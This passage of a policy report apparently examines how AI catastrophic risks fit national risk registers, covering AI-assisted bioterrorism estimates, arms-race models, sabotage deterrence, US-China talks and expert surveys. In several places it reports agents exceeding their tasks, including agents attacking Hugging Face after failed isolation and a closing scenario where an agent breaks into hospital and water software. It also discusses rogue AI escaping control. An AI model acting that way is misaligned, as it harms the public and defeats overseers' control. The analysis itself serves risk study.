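| Baseline | 0.3% | 0.6% | 2 | 1.5% | 3 |
| AI matches top virologists on the test | 1.5% | 3.0% | 3 | 7.3% | 4 |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make a known virus | 1.25% | 2.5% | 3 | 6.1% | 4 |
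| The same, with both safeguards | 0.4% | 0.8% | 2 | 2.0% | 3 |

A fivefold increase in the risk would move the epidemic by only one column. Choosing a different window would also move it by one column, and it isn't clear which window applies. The Forecasting Research Institute doesn't define "human-caused" in its summary, and the term could include both attacks and accidents.

These scores aren't directly comparable with those in the British register, because the experts forecast an epidemic anywhere in the world. If 100,000 deaths were spread evenly across the world's population, about 840 would be in Britain, a toll that scores 4 for impact. Britain might have no deaths if an epidemic stayed on another continent, but could have hundreds of thousands in a worse pandemic. The chance of a catastrophic impact within Britain must therefore be lower than the global figures, but the study doesn't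 show how much lower.

The 1.5% figure may not be a sound estimate of the current risk, even though AI has since met the condition. The researchers found that OpenAI's o3 model matched top virologists on the test in April 2025, which most participants had not expected until after 2030. But the experts may have assumed that a model this good at the test would also be very useful in a laboratory, and the trial gives some reason to doubt that. Its forecasters expected 27% of the beginners using mid-2025 AI models to finish the core sequence, but only 5.2% did.

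The estimate with safeguards also assumes that models stay private, which is a hard condition to meet. Companies can put limits on a private model, but they can't recall one that people have downloaded. Epoch AI estimated that freely downloadable models were only about four months behind the best ones, so any protection from keeping models private could be short-lived. Checks on DNA orders avoid this problem because they apply whichever model a customer has used.

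Another estimate, from *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, covers only lone attackers and combines past cases with expert judgement in a simple model. It assumes AI helps an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates make a pathogen as complex as a flu virus, and can also help them plan an attack. Under these assumptions, the annual chance of an epidemic rises from 0.15% to 1.0%, adding about 12,000 expected deaths a year. This implies an average of roughly 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. Another version of the paper gives a rise from 0.1% to 0.6%.

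Both estimates show a rise of roughly five to seven times, but they aren't independent measurements. Both rely on expert judgement about a kind of attack that has almost never happened. They are more useful for seeing which assumptions matter than for choosing between 0.6% and 1.5%.

### How biological entries absorb AI

The British register has no entry for an AI-designed pathogen. The danger is spread across other entries and documents:

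- **Attack entries:** the register covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attacks in three entries, which Staffordshire Prepared (2026), a local emergency-planning partnership, lists as smaller-, medium- and larger-scale.
- **The pandemic entry:** "disease X" covers the consequences of a severe outbreak.
- **The Chronic Risks Analysis:** the UK government discusses AI and engineering biology in separate chapters.

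The UK government includes all three attack entries among the country's most significant risks in its 2026 guide. An earlier version of one entry, the Cabinet Office's *Smaller scale CBRN attacks*, describes two biological scenarios, a small targeted release and a widespread one with catastrophic effects, and doesn't mention AI. It notes that Britain has never had a large deliberate CBRN attack. Its two smaller cases are the poisonings of Alexander Litvinenko with a radioactive substance in 2006 and Sergei Skripal with a nerve agent in 2018.

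The score for that entry is an average. Suppose an entry combines four scenarios, only one of them biological, and each has a likelihood score of 2. If AI raised the biological score to 3, the average would be 2.25, and the published score would probably stay at 2.

A deliberate pandemic might not get its own scenario, because officials could reasonably conclude that the register's "disease X" entry already covers it. The two scenarios are similar, and the experts' estimates of the likelihood of a human-caused epidemic over two years are well below the register's likelihood for disease X.

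The origin of a virus makes little difference to hospitals, since patients need the same care wherever it came from. The UK government recently rehearsed a pandemic with thousands of participants in Exercise Pegasus, which used an invented virus so that the lessons would apply to many diseases. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* argues that AI risk doesn't belong to any single domain, which also gives some support for treating AI as a contributing cause.

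Natural outbreaks and AI-assisted attacks require different preventive measures. Monitoring farm animals can give early warning of a natural outbreak, but it doesn't stop an attacker from getting help from a chat model. The experts forecast that the two safeguards would reduce the risk by about two-thirds. Unless the government estimates how much of the biological risk comes from AI, readers of the register can't tell how much such safeguards would benefit the country.

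Responsibility also becomes less clear. The health department can prepare vaccines and hospital beds, but it doesn't decide what AI companies may release. The owners of the biological entries must still give evidence of how AI affects those entries, but the example in the government's guide is a cyber attack, which gives the owners little idea of what to look for.

The response to an attack would also differ from the response to a natural outbreak, because police would have to find out who was responsible and scientists would need to know whether someone had altered the pathogen. A pandemic plan based only on natural outbreaks could easily leave this work out. The government has held its first computer-based exercise on detecting genetic engineering.

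Outside the register, the British government takes the danger seriously. In July 2026, it wrote that new technology was giving more people the skills and knowledge to do high-risk research cheaply. It plans to consider laws on AI's biological capabilities and decide whether to make its guidance on checking DNA orders compulsory. The United States has imposed new rules on these orders, according to a headline listed by Homeland Security News Wire.

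Britain is also setting up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money. The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*, which carries the government's description, says that OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million more, largely in computing and access to their models. The lab will begin with early detection, vaccines and treatments. Those would help in any pandemic, so ministers can justify funding them without knowing how much AI has raised the risk. They would need an estimate of that increase to justify restricting a model or design tool, and the government has published none they could use.

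## Arms races between great powers

A government that restricts its own AI models may fear falling behind rivals that don't. This fear can drive countries and their companies to race to build the most capable AI, and armed forces to race to put AI into weapons, intelligence and command. Developers who skip safety work to stay ahead could lose control of their AI, and commanders who have too little time to find out whether an alarm is real could start a war.

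The race to develop more capable AI models and the race to put AI to military use speed each other up, since a model that can do scientific research can also help plan a military operation. But they need different remedies, because slowing the training of new models wouldn't remove existing software from a missile-warning centre. Requiring a person to approve every strike would limit how militaries use AI without making new models safer to train.

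### Trading safety for speed

Rivals who all want to avoid a disaster can still make one likely. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) shows this with a simple mathematical model.

Each team in the model has a capability, meaning its skill at building AI, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The winner's safety level is its chance of avoiding disaster, so a team that wins with a safety level of 0.4 has a 60% chance of causing one.

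A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams, so a team doesn't mind who wins when *e* is 0 and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by *d*. The follower can let the leader win, or cut its own safety enough to overtake. If the leader's safety level is *s*, letting it win is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to the follower. Overtaking is worth slightly less than *s* − *d*, because the follower has to make up the whole gap by being less safe. Overtaking stops being worthwhile when *s* is no higher than *d*/*e*, so the leader chooses:

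*s* = *d*/*e*, up to a maximum of 1

For example, if the two capabilities are 0.9 and 0.7, the lead is 0.2. With an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60%. To win, the follower would have to cut its safety to just under 0.2, which would make winning worth just under 0.2 to it. Letting the leader win is worth 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, so the follower gains nothing by overtaking. The table shows the chance of disaster for other values.

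| Enmity | Lead of 0.2 | Lead of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 80% |
| 1 | 80% | 90% |

The closest and most hostile races are the most dangerous. With no rival, the leader would choose complete safety.

Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that information makes the race more dangerous. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and enmity is at its maximum, the average risk for two teams is 50% when neither team knows any capability, including its own, and 67% when each knows both capabilities. With five teams, the figures are 80% and 83%.

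These percentages aren't forecasts. The model assumes that the first powerful AI determines the whole outcome, that precautions always slow a team down, and that each team chooses its safety level only once.

Real developers can watch one another and change course. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and whenever the more advanced AI is ahead of it, the firms risk a disaster that would end both their profits. Both firms race if that risk is low. If it is high, racing can't last, and the leader pauses to let safety research catch up. At intermediate levels of risk, either pattern can persist, so a firm's best choice depends on what it expects its rival to do.

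In this model, secrecy makes restraint harder because a firm that hides its progress can build a large lead before its rival responds. Armstrong and colleagues' warning about information therefore depends on teams being unable to react to one another. Governments compete for years and can react, so openness probably helps them more than it hurts. Fudenberg and Koh wrote mainly about companies but think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

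Rivals may hold back only when the risk of disaster is very high. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) includes a calculation for a simplified two-player race in which each player is either always safe or always unsafe. Both players can settle on safety only if the unsafe choice carries a chance of disaster of about 52% or more. Below that, the only stable outcome is for both to be unsafe. The threshold depends on the rewards the researchers chose, but the calculation shows how a large prize can make it seem rational for each player to accept a high risk of disaster.

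### Warning times and nuclear forces

The military race is dangerous even if AI never becomes much more capable than people. National security experts interviewed for OpenAI's paper *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju et al., 2026) warned that AI could leave less time for decisions and make it politically easier to go to war.

Commanders need time to check missile warnings because most alarms about very rare events are false. Suppose a warning system detects every real attack and has a 1% chance of raising a serious false alarm in a given year, while the chance of a real attack that year is 0.01%. An alarm would then have about a 99% chance of being false. If AI made false alarms ten times rarer, that chance would still be about 91%. A commander who has two minutes rather than an hour to look for other evidence may have to trust the machine.

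If one side makes decisions faster, the other has a reason to do the same. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, says in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that China's armed forces have sought to use AI to act faster than their adversaries. He warns that commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. He also says there is still a lack of concrete scenarios showing how an AI error could start or escalate a war, which makes the danger hard to plan for.

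A commander can also misread events that are real. A drone that crosses a border because of a software fault looks the same on radar as one sent deliberately. Militaries could also use AI to generate false signals on a large scale to deceive each other, which would add to the confusion.

A deeper fear is that AI could weaken nuclear deterrence. A country is safer from a first strike if its enemy knows that some of its missiles would survive and strike back. Missiles on submarines and mobile launchers are likely to survive because they are hard to find. Pruet and colleagues imagine that AI makes research on detecting submarines ten times faster from 2030. By 2040, the field would have made a century's worth of progress at the earlier pace, while navies would still be commissioning submarines designed on the assumption that detection would improve much more slowly.

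The political scientist James Fearon doubts that AI would make a successful first strike possible. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection of essays by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), he writes that an attacker couldn't test such a complex operation in the real world. The defender could also use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and keep important systems off networks. An attacker that found 95% of an enemy's 200 warheads would still have to expect retaliation with the other ten.

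That is a good reason to think nuclear deterrence will survive, provided leaders believe it. In the same collection, Karl Mueller points out that stability depends on what decision-makers expect the technology to do. A government that wrongly believed its submarines were about to become visible might still put its forces on higher alert or strike first.

AI could also make war less likely by helping governments understand one another. Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous period is the one before very advanced AI arrives, when countries are unsure what their rivals have. She thinks a faster, more open race might therefore be safer. Miles Brundage replies, in effect, that speed makes companies and countries cut corners. Fudenberg and Koh's model supports Kreps's case for openness but not for speed.

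### Threatening sabotage

If rivals won't slow down voluntarily, they might force one another to. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang is now Meta's chief AI officer.

Hendrycks and colleagues expect governments in a race to accept extraordinary risks. They fear that officials who saw falling behind as intolerable might accept more than a 10% risk of losing control of AI. By comparison, when scientists worried before the first atomic test in 1945 that the bomb might ignite the atmosphere, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk at three in a million.

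Their argument starts with a country that rushes to build AI powerful enough to dominate everyone else. If it loses control of the system, its rivals are in danger. If it keeps control, they are at its mercy. The rivals therefore have reason to sabotage the project before it succeeds, and a country that expects sabotage has less reason to start. Their options, from mildest to most severe, are:

- spying on the developer's staff and communications
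- secretly damaging training runs or making chips fail
- openly attacking data centres or their power plants with cyber weapons
- bombing those sites
- threatening targets unrelated to AI

Hendrycks and colleagues think this deterrence already exists because data centres are so hard to protect. Burying one deep underground could multiply the construction time by three to five, and a rival could sabotage it before it opened. They still recommend that governments agree on what each step means, build large data centres away from cities and allow inspections, so that nobody attacks a site that only runs consumer services. They see the standoff as a temporary way to gain time for such agreements.

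A bid for dominance is harder to detect than a nuclear explosion, and a country that wants to stop one has to act on incomplete intelligence before the rival finishes. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe note in the same collection of essays that civilian and military AI are often functionally identical, so reliable monitoring would expose a country's military and economic secrets. The same chips could train a medical model one month and a weapons planner the next. A government might therefore miss the dangerous project or attack the medical one by mistake.

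Sabotage could also escalate into a wider conflict. Mueller observes that the victim of a cyber attack or covert sabotage may not know who was responsible, which weakens any threat to punish the attacker. Hendrycks and colleagues think sabotage has useful cover because it is difficult to tell from an ordinary failure. But sabotage doesn't deter a government that mistakes it for a software bug, because the government learns nothing about its rival's resolve. A government might also retaliate if it wrongly suspects that a bug was sabotage.

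AI agents could cause the same confusion without anyone ordering them to. If the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had broken into a Chinese military laboratory instead, officials in Beijing could reasonably have suspected the US government.

The proposal is therefore more convincing as a description of what a frightened country might do than as a plan for stability. Mueller's alternatives to retaliation include protecting the sites and reassuring rivals, for example by sharing technology or information. But protecting the sites can look like preparing to seek dominance, so it would probably work better alongside reassurance.

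### Calls to slow down

Leaders of the American AI industry publicly backed slower AI development in September 2026. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for "pacing the frontier", which means slowing development so that safety research and institutions can catch up. Fudenberg and Koh report that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon voiced support. More than 1,300 computer scientists asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed for such a slowdown. Critics warned that government intervention could mainly protect the profits of the leading companies.

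The US government did not agree to slow AI development. Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) reported that on 24 September, as President Xi Jinping visited Washington, President Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China took the same position. Yet The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported that Xi urged safeguards at the summit while Trump resisted curbs. Both accounts could be right, since a government can want people to stay in control of AI without wanting to limit its development.

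The visit did produce two agreements. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reported that the countries would set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. They would also start regular talks. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported that the White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI, and said the countries would meet by November. China's statement called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", The Express Tribune reported.

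US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the purpose of the talks on 10 November, saying he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models before release and for keeping human judgement in command (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) noted that he did not say whether the incident channel was working. Six days later, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad.

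Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep people involved in military decisions that use AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him saying both that people should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes and that they must be involved before either country launches a "major military operation". The second, narrower version could allow an AI system to shoot down a single aircraft by itself, and doing so by mistake could start a crisis.

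According to VOA, no written statement from the talks mentions the agreement. The Chinese account, reported in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), is more general: Xi told Trump that the countries should work together to keep AI under human control. A Czech report, iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*, recounts that Trump called minimal safeguards positive but said he and Xi hadn't discussed definitions. Neither government had explained how the agreement would work by the end of November, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). An officer with ten seconds to approve a machine's recommendation could satisfy a rule that requires only a person's involvement.

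The two leaders and President Putin of Russia also declared that nobody can win a nuclear war and agreed to talks on reducing nuclear risks. But *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, called three-way negotiations unfair and unrealistic at this stage because China's arsenal is much smaller than the other two.

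These agreements could reduce the danger of misread signals, especially if the incident channel works, but none of them limits how capable either country's AI may become. In Shenzhen, Trump rejected "any form of globalist regulation" that would control or stifle the technology, and the next day told reporters, "Whoever wins SI wins." Officials expected him to meet Xi again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

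### One race or several

Trump's remark assumes a single race with a winner. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, instead describes five:

- building AI that matches or exceeds people across most tasks
- using AI throughout the economy
- selling AI systems and standards to the rest of the world
- using AI in the armed forces and intelligence services
- avoiding a collapse in safety that leads to a large disaster

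The United States and China may be pursuing different goals in AI. The leading American companies openly aim to build AI that surpasses people, while much of China's official policy concerns adoption. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025, for example, sets a target of more than 70% use of AI devices and agents by 2027. If the goals do differ, the United States could slow the development of the most capable models without losing a race to China.

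The United States and China differ in emphasis. Some Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, also say they want to build human-level AI, and the Chinese government could change its priorities if an American breakthrough alarmed it. Bessent says that Chinese companies have ordered few of the American chips they are allowed to buy because the country is building its own supply. That could mean China is in less of a hurry, or that it is preparing for a longer contest.

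A race can be dangerous without a shared goal. If American officials wrongly believe that China is close behind, they have the same reason to cut corners as if it were. This objection also applies less to the military race, since both countries want forces that can act quickly.

Jackson gives a better reason to question the rush. He argues that the benefits of AI would build up over years and that accidents would reduce them, so a country that adopted AI later but managed the risks well could end up ahead. On this account, safety can help a country win, whereas it only slows a team down in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

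### Why registers handle a race poorly

An arms race, like a slow decline in trust, has no date on which an emergency begins, but it makes events such as a war, a cyber attack or a loss of control more likely. In the two-team example, lowering the enmity from 0.5 to 0.2 would cut the chance of disaster from 60% to zero. An official who wrote up the disaster would describe a failed AI system, because that is the event responders would face, and would treat the rivalry that led the developer to neglect safety as background.

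The Chronic Risks Analysis can include such a cause, but it gives the AI race only a sentence and no score. A score would be hard to produce because officials would need to know how much safety work foreign developers had skipped and how close their governments were to using AI in nuclear command. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing promotes secrecy, which makes public debate about the risks harder. Such secrecy also reduces the evidence officials can publish as the race intensifies.

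Britain's own military weaknesses would be even more sensitive. If analysts found that AI could soon track British submarines, publishing a higher likelihood of nuclear conflict could reveal this weakness to an enemy.

The government that writes the register may also be competing in the arms race. British ministers have urged the country and its allies to stay ahead in AI, and the White House treats American leadership in AI as a source of security. To describe the risk honestly, emergency planners would have to state that their own country's policy might increase it. They would also have to weigh that danger against the risk of falling behind, a political judgement they have no authority to make.

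Officials could still plan for some of the events a race might cause. One acute scenario could cover sabotage of American data centres that also run computer systems for British hospitals and banks. Another could cover a false missile warning during a crisis, and officials could rehearse who checks the evidence and who calls the other government. They could plan for both without deciding who started the race or which country should win it.

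## How expert surveys and academic threat models rank the threats

Researchers who survey experts can ask how much harm an arms race or a bioweapon could do, even if neither has a detailed scenario or a department in charge of the response. In late 2025, a panel of AI risk specialists assessed 24 risks this way and gave 18 of them at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. Other groups were asked different questions and gave much less alarming answers. Much of the gap comes from the surveys' different time horizons and definitions of catastrophe, but some comes from disagreement about how dangerous AI is.

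### The Delphi panel

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a June 2026 paper from MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland, reports a Delphi survey of 272 experts. In a Delphi survey, participants answer in several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. The answers are anonymous, so nobody has to defer to the most senior participant.

The researchers invited 826 people whom they knew from conferences, publications and referrals, or whom other participants had recommended. Of these, 163 completed the survey. Most of the other panellists presumably came through professional networks or a public self-nomination form. Panellists needed two years in a relevant job or three substantial research contributions. The panel covered 37 countries, but 79% of its members were from Europe or North America. Nearly half worked at universities, while only 12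 worked in government and nine at leading AI companies.

The first round took place in September 2025. In October and November, panellists saw the group's ratings and anonymous reasons and could revise their own ratings. All three rounds were completed by 214 panellists. Panellists rated severity only for risks they had expertise in, so the severity ratings in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* draw on 163 specialists for opaque AI decisions but only 68 for competition between developers and 34 for environmental harm.

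For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. The scale covers ten kinds of harm, and the table shows the top three levels for three of them.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substantial | 1–99 casualties | $1 million–$100 million | systematic voter suppression |
| Severe | up to 1 million deaths | $100 million–$10 billion | authoritarian takeover |
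| Catastrophic | over 1 million deaths | over $100 billion | global democratic collapse or permanent authoritarian rule |

The researchers originally set the catastrophic level at $10 billion, but raised it after a trial because some of the risks already caused more damage than that each year. As a result, a loss of $50 billion doesn't fit any level. They chose a five-year horizon because experts might have focused too much on current systems over three years, and would have been much less certain over ten or fifteen.

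Each expert considered two futures. In "business as usual", governments and companies take no extra measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce them. The researchers deliberately kept this description short, so the experts may have imagined quite different policies.

### What the panel estimated

These five risks had the highest average severity under business as usual. The last column shows which of the five threats compared in earlier sections is closest to each risk.

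| Risk | Average severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophe within five years | With mitigations | Closest threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% | power-seeking AI, pathogen design |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% | great-power arms race |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% | pathogen design |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% | concentration of power |
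| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% | epistemic degradation |

The order of the five means little, since only 0.05 points separate the first from the last. The estimates are also imprecise. For weapons and cyberattacks, the 95% range for the chance of catastrophe runs from 15.1% to 27.5%.

Average severity is a poor guide to which risks could be catastrophic. A risk that was certain to do severe harm would average 4, while one with an even chance of doing negligible or catastrophic harm would average 3. AI that pursues its own goals in conflict with people's, the category closest to power-seeking AI, is not in the top five. Yet the panel gave it about a 17% chance of causing a catastrophe, higher than for false information. It put the chance at 9% with mitigations.

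The match with the five threats is loose in other places too:

- **Dangerous capabilities** include deception, persuasion, hacking, weapons design and self-copying, whether a person misuses them or a system uses them by itself.
- **Competitive dynamics** covers companies as well as countries. Its definition is about releasing unsafe systems in a hurry, so it leaves out much of the military danger, such as shorter warning times for nuclear forces.
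- **Weapons and cyberattacks** puts engineered viruses together with malware, autonomous weapons and nuclear weapons.
- **Power centralisation** includes the unfair distribution of wealth. An AI-assisted coup in one country would count as severe on the scale, not catastrophic.
- **False information** covers only errors that AI spreads inadvertently. The panel rated deliberate disinformation separately, along with "loss of consensus reality", which is closer to epistemic degradation.

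The panel's ranking also depended on the question asked. When all 272 experts picked up to three risks that concerned them most, the most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%), followed by power centralisation (23.5%), disinformation and influence (22.1%), and loss of consensus reality and dangerous capabilities (21.6% each). Competitive dynamics dropped out of the top five, which included two forms of damage to public knowledge (disinformation and influence, and loss of consensus reality).

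The experts agreed more about who should act. They considered AI users and the public the most vulnerable, but assigned most of the responsibility to general-purpose AI developers, governments, regulators and standards bodies. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* compares this to aviation, where passengers face the danger but engineers and regulators are mainly responsible for preventing it.

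### How to read the 10% figure

The University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026), a press release, reports that the experts saw at least a 10% probability of catastrophic outcomes from AI. The researchers asked about each risk separately and never asked for an overall probability. If the separate estimates are consistent with one another, the chance of at least one catastrophe can't be lower than the highest of them, 21.5%. If 18 risks each had an independent 10% chance, that chance would be 1 − 0.9^18, or about 85%. The panel's answers probably imply a figure between the two, because a single disaster could count under several headings. A large cyber attack, for example, might involve dangerous capabilities, competition and weapons.

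A financial loss of $100 billion is enough to count as catastrophic, and the published estimates don't separate deaths from financial or political harm, so a 10% estimate doesn't mean a 10% chance of a million deaths. One panellist, commenting on discrimination by AI, doubted that modest measures could keep the losses below $20 billion a year. Losses at that rate would total $100 billion over five years, so the panellist seems to have reached the catastrophic level by adding up ordinary losses. British officials would treat losses like these as a chronic problem.

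The researchers acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than other experts, and that specialists tend to give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than skilled forecasters do. They found the estimates broadly consistent with those on forecasting platforms, to within a factor of ten. But the platform question they cite concerns 1,000 deaths or a $200 billion loss, and 1,000 deaths is a much easier threshold to reach than a million.

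The Delphi survey isn't independent of the Australian stress test, either. Greg Sadler, who led the Australian work, is one of the Delphi paper's 188 authors, many of whom also served on the panel. The two surveys drew on overlapping communities, so their agreement that AI is dangerous is weaker confirmation than it looks.

The final round also ended eight months before agents attacked Hugging Face. At the time, some panellists thought that no AI system could form its own goals, while others doubted that practical controls would be enough. The attack may have changed some panellists' minds on both points.

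### National security professionals

People who work in national security are a useful comparison because they deal with wars and attacks rather than mainly with AI. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* reports answers that 111 of them gave between 30 April and 15 July 2026. The respondents included current and former officials, military officers and academic or technical experts, and nearly half had worked for the US defence department. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter controls on advanced AI, supported the project.

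The respondents were most worried about adversaries misusing AI, which 72% placed among the top three threats to American security. Automated disinformation came second. 33% thought AI already added meaningfully to the risk of bioweapons, and another 37% expected it to do so within two to three years. Some were alarmed by AI-designed pathogens, while others thought making and spreading a pathogen would remain the main obstacle.

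Respondents also worried about the arms race. Just over half expected AI to make escalation between the United States and China more likely. Their main concern in the military section was that AI would speed up decisions beyond human control. They saw accidental nuclear use, caused by a mistaken warning or a misreading, as a bigger danger than a deliberate attack.

A third of respondents expected AI to operate beyond human control within ten years, with no way to regain control. Forty percent saw at least a 5% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe, defined in the survey as at least 10 million deaths, by 2050. The other 60% therefore put the chance below 5%, though many of them considered AI a serious security problem. Of those who answered both questions, 61% rated the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they considered acceptable.

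None of the survey's respondents was highly confident that operators could regain control of a rogue AI system used for cyber operations, and 48% thought whether they could depended entirely on how people had set the system up. The survey closed two days after Hugging Face shut out its attackers, so the attack can't have influenced many of the answers.

### AI compared with other dangers

For its *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026), the World Economic Forum surveyed over 1,300 experts about many kinds of risk, in the current year and over two and ten years. Unlike a survey that covers only AI, this one can show whether experts worry more about AI than about floods or wars.

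| Risk | Rank over two years | Rank over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Adverse outcomes of AI | 30 | 5 |
| Misinformation and disinformation | 2 | 4 |
| State-based armed conflict | 5 | outside the top 10 |
| Concentration of strategic resources and technologies | outside the top 10 | 11 |

AI also ranked eighth for 2026 alone but 30th over two years, probably because the questions differed. For 2026, each respondent chose a single top risk, and the 4% who chose AI put it eighth. The two-year ranking uses severity scores, so a small, very worried group has less effect on it.

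The Forum suggests that respondents saw the dangers of AI as distant or as part of other risks, such as disinformation or armed conflict. If the second explanation is right, the survey has a problem much like the register's. A respondent who feared that AI would make wars more likely might have given armed conflict a high score and AI a low one.

The Cabinet Office's *UK Public Survey of Risk Perception, Resilience and Preparedness 2026* asked 10,791 people about emergencies. Of these, 42% thought a cyber attack on critical infrastructure was likely to affect their area within two years, and 28% thought the same of war, up from 19% a year earlier. But the published questionnaire lists 15 emergencies and has no question about AI. It asks about the area within 15 to 20 minutes' walk of a person's home, which suits local emergencies such as floods and power cuts but not threats such as an arms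 race.

The Office for National Statistics asks adults in Great Britain whether AI will benefit them. By June 2026, the share who disagreed that it would was at its highest since November 2023. This is a sign of declining enthusiasm, but people can expect no personal benefit from AI without expecting a disaster.

### Older forecasts of extinction

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which brought together subject specialists and superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions. Over several months, they made forecasts, exchanged arguments and revised their answers. In the results, published in 2023, the AI specialists put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at about 3%, while the superforecasters put it at about 0.4%. Different definitions can't easily explain the gap, because both groups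 answered the same question and had access to each other's reasons.

Some of the tournament's short-term AI forecasts can now be checked, and both groups underestimated progress. The specialists gave AI about a 9% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the superforecasters gave it about 2%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. The specialists were closer, which is a reason not to defer to the superforecasters on everything. But being better at predicting AI's progress in mathematics does not necessarily make the specialists better at predicting whether it will kill everyone.

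Answers about extinction also depend heavily on wording. Katja Grace and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023 for the AI Impacts project. The median researcher gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The median rose to 10% when the question specified that the cause would be people's inability to control AI, even though a narrower event can't be more likely than the broader one that includes it. Naming a cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine, and officials who ask experts to score a vivid scenario could get inflated answers for the same reason.

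### Sorting threats by cause

Academic threat models explain how a threat could arise, but they don't usually rank threats by probability. Their categories affect which dangers readers notice.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), by Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside, has four categories based on cause:

- **Malicious use:** someone deliberately uses AI to do harm.
- **AI races:** competition pushes companies or countries to accept more danger.
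- **Organisational risks:** accidents happen because the people developing AI have poor safety practices.
- **Rogue AIs:** people lose control of a system that pursues its own goals.

Three of the five threats fall at least partly under malicious use, because that category includes bioterrorism, persuasive AI and attempts to concentrate power. Races and rogue AIs match the other two fairly well. Organisational risk has no counterpart among the five, although it describes much of what went wrong in July 2026, when OpenAI failed to keep its agents isolated. Emergency planners would probably find this category the most familiar, because they already prepare for industrial accidents with similar causes.

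The Delphi panel used a more detailed scheme, the AI Risk Repository, which sorts most of the 1,725 risks found in 74 existing frameworks into 24 groups. A detailed list makes it harder to overlook a danger but easier to count one twice. For example, the Delphi paper acknowledges that an AI system that helps someone make a bioweapon fits under both dangerous capabilities and weapons.

Both schemes list each danger separately. In the polycrisis model introduced earlier, the Oxford philosopher Adam Bales instead describes harms that build on one another. On this view, a ranking could be misleading even if every score in it were accurate, because the greatest danger might come from several harms combined.

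### From a race to a failed response

Suppose two countries each believe the other is about to overtake it in AI. A developer in one of them skips the last month of security testing on a new agent to release it first. The agent goes beyond its task, as agents did in the 2026 incidents, and breaks into software that many hospitals and water companies use.

Officials ask the companies to disconnect the software and warn people not to drink the water. Within an hour, fake recordings circulate in which a minister admits that the warning is a drill. Chatbots that rely on early news reports tell users that the supply is safe. Some companies stay connected, and many people keep drinking the water. The other country's government, which has suffered similar failures, suspects an attack and responds by speeding up its own AI programme.

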